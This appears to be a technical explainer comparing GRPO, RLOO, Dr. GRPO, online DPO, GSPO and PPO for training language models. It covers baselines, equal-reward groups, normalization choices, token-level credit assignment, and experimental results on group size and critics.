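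*Le Critique* proposes TETHER, a compromise for developers who already sample groups of responses. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the mean reward of the other responses in the group. TETHER starts the critic's weight at zero and adjusts it after each batch according to which mixture best predicted the rewards, so an untrained critic has less influence on the policy. TETHER did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on Sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

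Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic two extra machines with eight H200 GPUs each, one to train it and one to serve its predictions. That raised the total from two machines to four on the short puzzles, from three to five on programs and from four to six on Sudoku. One machine can do both jobs, but predictions then have to wait for training steps to finish. The runs with and without the critic used the same number of responses but not the same amount of computing, so we don't know how well the group baseline would have done with the extra machines. Using them for larger batches might well have narrowed the gap, since Wei and colleagues found that a critic helps most when batches are small.

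## The within-group baseline in GRPO and its likeness to online DPO

GRPO takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt, so it needs no critic. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

and every token of the response gets this same number. In the multiplication example the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A has an advantage of 1.73 and B, C and D each have −0.58.

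*DeepSeekMath* drops the critic partly because it takes extra memory and compute, and partly because a reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Comparing responses within a group also suits reward models, which are trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

The division puts every group on the same scale. If a reward model scored the four responses 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, A would again get 1.73, although it is hardly better than the rest. GRPO therefore keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a group but loses their absolute size.

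### Leave-one-out baselines

A baseline leaves the gradient unbiased if it doesn't depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. The group mean doesn't meet this condition, because it includes the response's own reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to learning from human feedback, uses the mean reward of the other responses instead. A's baseline is then 0 and its advantage is 1, while B's baseline is 1/3 and its advantage is −1/3.

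These are exactly 4/3 of 0.75 and −0.25, the advantages from subtracting the group mean without dividing. In general, if $b_i$ is the mean of the other rewards,

$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r) = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

Including a response's own reward in the baseline thus shrinks all advantages by the same factor, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use this identity to show that Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the same advantages as RLOO up to a constant factor. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main practical differences between RLOO and GRPO are the placement of the KL penalty and the use of clipping.

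A small group gives only a rough estimate of the expected reward. When the policy is right a quarter of the time, 42% of groups of four responses contain exactly one right answer. Another 21% contain two, which doubles the baseline to 0.5, and 32% contain none.

### Groups with equal rewards

If all four responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty, if there is one, affects the policy. The same happens if all four are right. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the probability of such a group is

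$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

At a success probability of $p = 0.1$, the chance that all responses get the same reward is 0.66 for groups of four and 0.19 for groups of sixteen. GRPO gets no reward signal from such groups, and online DPO finds no pair to train on. PPO could still learn from four failures. If its critic had predicted 0.25, each response would get an advantage of −0.25.

To see how common these groups are, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that includes Llama 3.1 8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each problem.

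| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with equal rewards | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

The model failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7%. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as useless at any group size. This is too pessimistic for some of them, because a policy with a 1% success rate on a problem would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time.

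The share of groups with equal rewards can also grow during training, as the policy learns to solve more prompts on every attempt. Each batch then contains fewer useful groups, and its gradient becomes noisier. *DAPO* (2025) addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong and draws more prompts until the batch is full. The project trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 responses per prompt and added its changes to GRPO one after another. Dynamic sampling was added last and brought the largest gain, from 42 to 50 on AIME 2024, where plain GRPO had scored 30. That gain might have been different without the earlier changes.

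Dynamic sampling requires more responses, 3.5 times as many in a simulation by Bay and Yearick. *DAPO* argues that sampling time increases by a smaller factor, since a few very long responses take up most of it. Its run with dynamic sampling also reached the same accuracy sooner than the run without it.

A small set of prompts makes the problem worse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts but did learn from 1,000. With 30, each prompt came up about 80 times, and the proposed explanation is that most prompts soon produced groups in which every response received the same reward. Such a group gives no reward gradient, even if every response in it is unsafe. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper does not report how many groups had equal rewards.

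### Are group advantages biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the advantages are systematically wrong in the groups that do contribute. Their main theorem covers only mixed groups, which have at least one right and one wrong answer. It assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and independent across responses, and that advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Under these conditions, the baseline is on average too high for prompts the policy solves less than half the time and too low for those it solves more than half the time.

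On a hard prompt, a mixed group of four, with both right and wrong answers, has a mean of at least 0.25, even if the policy's true success rate is 0.1. On the multiplication problem, where the true rate is 0.25, the mean over mixed groups averages 0.36. Right answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too little blame. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias, and that a similar bias can occur with graded rewards.

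This matters less for training than the title suggests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased when all groups are included. On the multiplication problem, the average reward is 0.36 in mixed groups, 0 in all-wrong groups and 1 in the rare all-right groups. Weighted by how often each type occurs, the overall average is exactly 0.25. Groups with equal rewards add nothing to the gradient, whether or not the software discards them. The average update without the division is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the true policy gradient, on easy and hard prompts alike. Dynamic sampling also doesn't change the relative weight of prompts, provided the replacements come from the same dataset.

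Yang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the policy's current ability from its success in earlier batches, then gives more weight to prompts that are hard for it and less to easy ones. The correction improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement may only show that emphasizing hard prompts is useful, which could be true even if the gradient had no bias to correct.

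### The gradient that GRPO and DPO share

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update turns out to have nearly the same form as DPO's. Write $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the direction that makes response $i$ more likely, and suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses are right. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so the two possible advantages are

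$$\hat A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

Let $\bar g_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average directions of the right and wrong responses. Adding up the group then gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{G}\Big(k \hat A_{\text{right}}\, \bar g_{\text{right}} + (G-k)\hat A_{\text{wrong}}\, \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\Big) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

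Bay and Yearick point out that the factor in front is the group's standard deviation, which GRPO also divides by. The formula holds for the first update after sampling, provided there is no clipping, KL penalty or length adjustment.

A difference between two averages is also the average difference over all right–wrong pairs. For A and the three wrong responses, the update is

$$0.433\,\Big(g_A - \frac{g_B + g_C + g_D}{3}\Big) = 0.144\,\big[(g_A - g_B) + (g_A - g_C) + (g_A - g_D)\big].$$

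When online DPO compares A with B, its descent step is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_A - g_B)$, where $m$ is the margin between their implicit rewards. Both methods thus build their updates from the same differences. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the pairwise gradients of GRPO and DPO are equivalent up to positive weights. The theorem does not imply that the two methods end with the same policy, because different positive weights can change the direction of the overall update.

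Graded rewards allow a similar rearrangement. Without the division by the standard deviation,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)\big)\, g_i = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j).$$

Each pair now counts in proportion to the gap between its scores, which online DPO ignores.

### Where the updates differ

DPO's weight depends on how far the policy has already separated a pair, relative to the reference. In the earlier worked example, it fell from $0.5\beta$ to $0.378\beta$ as training separated A from B. GRPO's advantages contain no such comparison. GRPO's weight depends on how many responses in the group are right. The following table shows this for groups of sixteen. The last column assumes that online DPO picks one right and one wrong response from the group, with a margin of zero.

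| Right answers | GRPO advantage, right / wrong | GRPO weight | Dr. GRPO weight | Online DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no pair |
| 1 | 3.87 / −0.26 | 0.242 | 0.059 | 0.5β |
| 4 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.5β |
| 8 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.5β |
| 12 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.5β |
| 15 | 0.26 / −3.87 | 0.242 | 0.059 | 0.5β |

GRPO's weight doubles as the policy improves from one right answer in sixteen to eight, then falls as the prompt becomes easy. Online DPO's weight on a new pair stays the same until the implicit rewards begin to separate right answers from wrong ones.

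GRPO also uses all sixteen responses, whereas online DPO usually trains on two and discards the rest. If online DPO pairs one right and one wrong response at random, its average update at zero margin points in the same direction as GRPO's, but each update is noisier. A developer could also apply the DPO loss to every right–wrong pair in the group.

The third difference appears when the policy takes several gradient steps on one batch. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) writes GRPO's clipped objective as a sum over right–wrong pairs, in which the right and wrong answers reach their clipping limits separately. In DPO, a single weight scales the updates for both answers in a pair, so a large rise in the preferred answer's probability also weakens the push against the rejected one.

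Li, Lan and Qi think GRPO still makes too little use of the contrast between right and wrong answers, because the policy assigns each response its probability without conditioning on the others. Their variant adds the wrong answers to the prompt when the policy evaluates a right one, and vice versa. This raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

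Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so its weight is the square of GRPO's, as the table shows. An evenly split group of sixteen counts about twice as much as a group with one right answer under GRPO, and more than four times as much under Dr. GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO partly to remove the extra weight that the division gives very easy and very hard prompts, which they call a difficulty bias.

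For large groups, Bay and Yearick describe the two objectives exactly. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

so a small increase in the success rate is worth 2 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and 4.6 on one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

With very large groups, Big-Math prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of GRPO's total gradient and 13.9% of Dr. GRPO's. Ordinary group sizes narrow this difference, because in most groups for these prompts every response gets the same reward. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% for GRPO and 14.3% for Dr. GRPO.

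The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-weight policy, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, and Dr. GRPO to 88%. GRPO's lead may come partly from larger steps. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so every update is at least doubled at a given learning rate. The simulated prompts also shared no weights, so progress on one could not help or harm another, as it would in a language model.

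Online DPO also weights prompts by difficulty, in a way that depends on how it selects pairs. With two samples per prompt, a prompt with success rate $p$ yields a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, so at zero margin the average update weights prompts as Dr. GRPO does. If one right and one wrong response are instead picked from sixteen samples, a prompt with a single success counts as much as an evenly split one, which puts more emphasis on very easy and very hard prompts than GRPO does.

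### Dividing by length

The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. Suppose C is 100 tokens long and D is 1,000, and both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token then contributes −0.0058 in C and −0.00058 in D. Greater length therefore weakens both the penalty per token for a wrong answer and the reward per token for a right one. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy learns from this to write shorter responses when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

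Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the averaging causes some of the growth in response length during GRPO training, which developers had often taken for a sign of better reasoning. However, the comparison changed both divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

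Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in five open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. Online DPO avoids the problem because its implicit reward sums the log-ratios of all the tokens without dividing by their number.

*DAPO* averages over all the tokens in a group, so every token counts equally and long responses have more influence. This change raised its AIME score only from 41 to 42, but made training more stable.

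Other studies disagree about how much the averaging matters. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it has a minor effect on GRPO because right and wrong responses usually contribute about equally to the gradient. The effect was larger in GSPO, a variant that computes one importance ratio for the whole response. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO with per-response averaging was unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stable on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose responses to the same prompt varied less in length. The averaging may therefore cause problems only when a group mixes very short and very long responses.

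### GRPO with two responses

GRPO most resembles DPO when a group has only two responses. If one is right and the other wrong, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The update is $\frac{1}{2}(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}})$, which is DPO's update at zero margin apart from the factor β. BPO's most frequent setting keeps online DPO at this margin throughout.

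In a group of two responses, the size of the gap between their rewards does not affect the advantages. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.9 and 0.0. GRPO therefore uses only the ranking of the two responses, as online DPO does.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, use this case to argue that GRPO works because it contrasts right answers with wrong ones, and does not need an accurate baseline. They reason that two responses to the same prompt have much in common, so the gradients that raise their probabilities should overlap, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the shared noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two gradients, subtracting the best multiple of the wrong answer's gradient reduces the variance by a fraction $\rho^2$. But GRPO always subtracts the full gradient, which reduces the variance only if the correlation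 is high enough (above one half when both gradients are equally noisy). Wu and colleagues give reasons to expect a correlation but do not measure it.

They also show that two-response GRPO estimates the baseline indirectly. If $p$ is the true success rate, a right answer gets an advantage of +1 when its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise. Its average advantage is therefore $1-p$, the reward minus the true success rate. A wrong answer averages $-p$, which is also the reward minus the success rate. Over many updates, two-response GRPO thus weights prompts as Dr. GRPO does, even though it divides by the standard deviation.

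Their main experiment compared groups of 2 and 16 on about 7,500 mathematics problems over ten epochs. Training used 150,000 responses with groups of 2 and 1.2 million with groups of 16. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks (MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench), with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model and training problems | Before training | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, 2 / 16 |
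|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 / 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 / 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO-Math subset | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-Math subset | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 / 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues calculate that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. But the 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. The distilled model kept 96% of the final score but 85% of the improvement. Groups of 16 had higher average accuracy in all 15 comparisons that used a 1.5B model, and only the 7B model sometimes did better with groups of two.

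Wu and colleagues changed other settings along with group size. To keep 512 responses in every batch, they used 256 prompts with groups of two and 32 prompts with groups of 16. Training with groups of two therefore took about 290 updates instead of 2,300, at eight times the learning rate. In a longer run on MATH, they replaced groups whose responses all received the same reward, as *DAPO* does, and groups of two then outperformed ordinary GRPO with groups of 16 in less time. All the paper's theory and its main results concern right-or-wrong rewards.

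Several other studies found small groups noisier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tried groups of 2, 4 and 8 on a 1.5B model, and training fluctuated most with groups of 2. Larger groups took more compute per step, which suggests that the number of prompts stayed fixed and smaller groups meant smaller batches. If so, these results do not contradict those of Wu and colleagues, who added prompts to make up for the smaller groups. A stronger KL penalty can reduce the fluctuations, but too strong a penalty slows learning.

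With 7B models and group sizes from 4 to 32, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that models trained with the largest groups learned the most from a given amount of data. When compute was the limit, small groups worked better if it was scarce and large groups if it was plentiful. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, in which small groups slightly reduced accuracy but needed much less compute.

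The usual concern about groups of two is hard prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends groups of two for success rates between 30% and 70%, and warns that below 10% both responses often fail. At 10%, a pair has equal rewards 82% of the time. But eight pairs require as many responses as one group of sixteen, and the chance that at least one pair contains both a right and a wrong answer is 80%, compared with 81% for the larger group. The warning therefore applies mainly to a developer who cuts the group size without sampling more pairs. If the extra pairs come from later passes over the data, the policy may have improved in the meantime, making a right answer more likely.

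## Credit for a whole response or for each token

GRPO and online DPO treat all the tokens of a response alike. In GRPO, every token of A gets A's advantage. In online DPO, the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, so the same weight applies to each. PPO's critic can give each token a different advantage. With the critic's predictions from the earlier example, A's three steps get the following credit.

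| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Online DPO, A against B at zero margin | 0.5β | 0.5β | 0.5β |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| PPO, λ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The units differ between methods, so values can be compared only within a row. At λ = 0, PPO gives 80% of the credit to the multiplication in step 2, while GRPO and online DPO reward the easy addition as much as the multiplication. GRPO and online DPO also penalize good steps in bad responses. Response B adds 340 and 58 correctly, but both methods make that addition less likely.

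### Why uniform credit works on average

Uniform credit looks crude, but its average is correct. Let $V(x, y_{\le t})$ be the average final reward once token $t$ is in place, and $V(x, y_{<t})$ the average just before it. Then, for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

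The same token appears with many different continuations, and averaging over them replaces $r$ with $V(x, y_{\le t})$. Any baseline that does not depend on the token leaves the average unchanged, so $V(x, y_{<t})$ can replace $b$. The right-hand side is the update PPO would make at λ = 0 with a perfect critic. The push against B's correct addition also averages out, because every other continuation of the same wrong products gets an equal penalty.

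The drawback is noise. Suppose the policy writes 24 as 20 + 4 half the time and as 4 + 20 the other half, and is equally likely to reach 408 either way. A correct response still pushes up the probability of whichever form it used. If a single weight controls this choice and the baseline is 0.25, the push on that weight has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.047. In the earlier one-weight example, where the weight set the chance of a right answer, the variance was the same but the mean was 0.1875.

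Adding 100 irrelevant choices, each with its own weight, to that one decisive choice leaves the useful signal unchanged but makes the total variance 101 times as large. The batch would then have to be 101 times as large to restore the signal-to-noise ratio. A perfect critic at λ = 0 would give every irrelevant choice an advantage of zero.

### Shared openings within a group

Some of this noise cancels when responses share an opening. All four responses begin with 24 = 20 + 4, and their GRPO advantages add up to zero, so the first step gets no net push. A process reward model scores each step of a response separately. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that GRPO behaves as if it had one wherever responses in a group start with identical text.

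When several responses share a token and everything before it, the gradient for that token is the same in all of them, so only the sum of their advantages matters, and replacing each advantage with their average leaves that sum unchanged. This proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that counts every token equally, as *DAPO*'s does. If each number is one token, the effective credit along A is as follows.

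| Text in A | Responses that share it | Mean reward | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 = 20 + 4, 17 × 20 = | A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 0 |
| 340, | A, B, D | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 17 × 4 = | A, B | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | A | 1 | 1.73 |

The mean rewards are rough estimates of the values a critic would have to learn. Online DPO benefits in the same way, because when it compares A with B, the terms for the shared text before 68 and 58 cancel. The update therefore starts where the two responses first differ.

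After that point the credit is uniform again, and the easy addition gets as much credit as the 68. Openings also count as shared only if their text matches exactly. A response that opened with the equivalent 24 = 4 + 20 would share nothing with the others after the first token or two. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* reports that shared openings arise very often in practice, based on training a 1.5B model with groups of 6 and 36. The hidden process rewards are therefore real, but they are only another description of the ordinary GRPO update and add nothing to it.

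The paper also considers it a flaw that, if most responses with a certain opening fail, GRPO makes that opening less likely, even in the one response that succeeded. I would not call this behaviour an error, since the exact policy gradient also lowers the probability of an opening that usually leads to failure. A modified method, λ-GRPO, adds a normalizing factor for shared steps. It reached higher validation accuracy than GRPO and trained about twice as fast.

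### Does DPO learn token-level credit?

DPO's derivation treats a response as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, derive it again for a model that chooses one token at a time, and argue that DPO learns credit for individual tokens without being told to. Their starting point is that the implicit reward splits into token terms:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

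For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ of the KL-regularized objective, each term has a definite meaning:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<t}).$$

$V^*$ corresponds to a critic's prediction. At the prompt it equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that dropped out of DPO's loss, and later in the response it is the same quantity for the text so far. The right-hand side has the form of PPO's temporal-difference residual, which measures how much a token changes the predicted total reward. Summing it over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*$ at the prompt. This prompt value is the same for both responses in a pair.

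Suppose the reference policy's chance of reaching 408 is 0.25 at the start of A, 0.30 after the first step and 0.90 after the second. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's token terms for the three steps are 0.06, 0.52 and 0.07, compared with 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10 for PPO at λ = 0. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore single out the second step about as sharply as PPO with a perfect critic.

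Learning the correct division is difficult because DPO's loss depends only on the sum of the terms. A policy that put the whole 0.65 on the final addition would have the same loss on this pair as one that divided it correctly. Only other pairs can distinguish the two policies, such as one in which a response with the right products loses because of a wrong addition. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determines how accurate the learned credit is. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes the supervision as covering the full sequence, with the model generalizing from it to key tokens "to some extent".

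There is little direct evidence. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a Pythia 2.8B model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then looked at its token terms for two summaries of a post about a job interview. One summary was accurate, and in the other they had changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The terms stood out at the false details and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the example was hand-picked, and the false details were also the surprising words in the text. Rafailov and colleagues describe the result as qualitative and call for a large-scale study.

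They also tested search. If the model's probabilities encode future reward, looking several tokens ahead for a likelier response should find a better one. Keeping five candidate continuations at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward. The improvement from search fits the theory but doesn't show that the credit for any given token is right.

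*Se-DPO* (2026) found that the token terms keep changing during training. The overall ranking of tokens gradually approached its final form, but the 20% of tokens with the largest terms at earlier checkpoints only partly overlapped with the top 20% at the end. So a token's credit early in a DPO run is a poor predictor of its final credit.

### Token log-ratios as dense rewards

Even imperfect token terms may be useful to another algorithm. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) first trains a model with DPO on stored preferences, then uses its log-ratios as rewards for PPO, so that PPO gets a reward at every token. The method, called Reinforced Token Optimization, gives token $t$ the reward

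$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta_3\, r(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T],$$

in the form set out by *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026). The first term is the DPO model's opinion of the token, the second is PPO's usual KL penalty, and the third is the judge's score at the last token $T$.

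If the DPO model were optimal, its token terms would differ from the true rewards only by changes in $V^*$, and adding these to a reward function doesn't change which policy is best. With an imperfect DPO model, the best policy may change, and PPO will optimize the model's mistakes, much as it does those of a bad critic at low λ. Implicit rewards generalize less well to unfamiliar data, so such mistakes become more likely as the policy moves away from the DPO model's training data.

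This idea also works without preference pairs. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a log-ratio reward on outcome labels, such as whether an answer is right, and computes step rewards from the partial sums. These models beat other process reward models on the MATH benchmark and took much less effort to develop. An ordinary cross-entropy loss, which needs only single labelled responses, worked particularly well. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, which produces them automatically by sampling continuations, did not improve the models further. Perhaps the outcome labels already contained the information, or the step labels were poor.

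### GSPO and the unit of correction

GRPO computes one advantage for the whole response but a separate importance ratio for each token. This mismatch matters once the policy has changed since sampling. An exact correction for old samples would weight each response by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)$, the product of all its token ratios. That product varies enormously when responses are thousands of tokens long, so PPO and GRPO use only each token's own ratio.

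Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that these token ratios add noise that builds up over long responses, and that this can make training collapse beyond repair. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages but replaces the token ratios with one ratio per response:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \rho_t\Big).$$

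Suppose the ratios for A's three steps are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9. GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2 drops the first step's gradient and weights the other two by 1.0 and 0.9. GSPO weights all three by their geometric mean, 1.105, or drops the whole response if that mean is beyond its clipping limit.

GSPO's limits are tiny because they apply to an average ratio. Zheng and colleagues let it fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. In a 1,000-token response, a rise of 0.0004 still makes the whole response about 1.5 times as likely.

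Part of the theoretical argument in "Group Sequence Policy Optimization" is weak. The paper objects that GRPO draws only one sample from each next-token distribution, but a weight from one sample is still right on average, and a batch contains many samples. A more serious problem is that a token's ratio doesn't correct for the surrounding text, which also helped earn the reward. GSPO's ratio isn't the exact correction either, because its exponent changes the value of the full-response ratio.

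The experiments are more persuasive. Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same response had changed, so token ratios fluctuated. GRPO trained properly only when the software recorded and reused the old choices. GSPO didn't need this workaround and did better on mathematics and programming with the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team adopted GSPO for its Qwen3 models.

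*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested where the benefit comes from by removing GSPO's importance weights but keeping the clipping of whole responses. On the same type of model, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. The benefit therefore seems to come from the clipping, and the corrected weights may be unnecessary.

According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), using a single ratio for the whole response obscures credit for individual tokens. I think this confuses the ratio with credit. A token's ratio measures how far the policy has moved since sampling, not how much the token contributed to the reward. GRPO doesn't assign that kind of credit to individual tokens, so a single ratio can't obscure it, and Zheng and colleagues describe a variant of GSPO that allows a different advantage for each token. For long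 agent tasks, *ACLArena* (2026) used GSPO at every stage of training because of its stability. Online DPO in its original form avoids the mismatch because it takes one step per batch and its loss compares whole responses.

### When a critic is worth its cost

If uniform credit is right on average and only noisier, a large enough batch should make up for the lack of a critic. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and number of rollouts per update, so the main difference was how each computed its advantages.

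The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, a Qwen3.5-4B agent ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and its reward depended on hidden tests. PPO used one rollout per prompt and GRPO up to 16. The critic was pretrained and had access to the reference solution or the hidden tests. Wei and colleagues also varied α, the parameter in the length-adaptive λ formula, where a lower value makes PPO rely more on the critic's predictions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

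| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
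| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts and 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 or more rollouts, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

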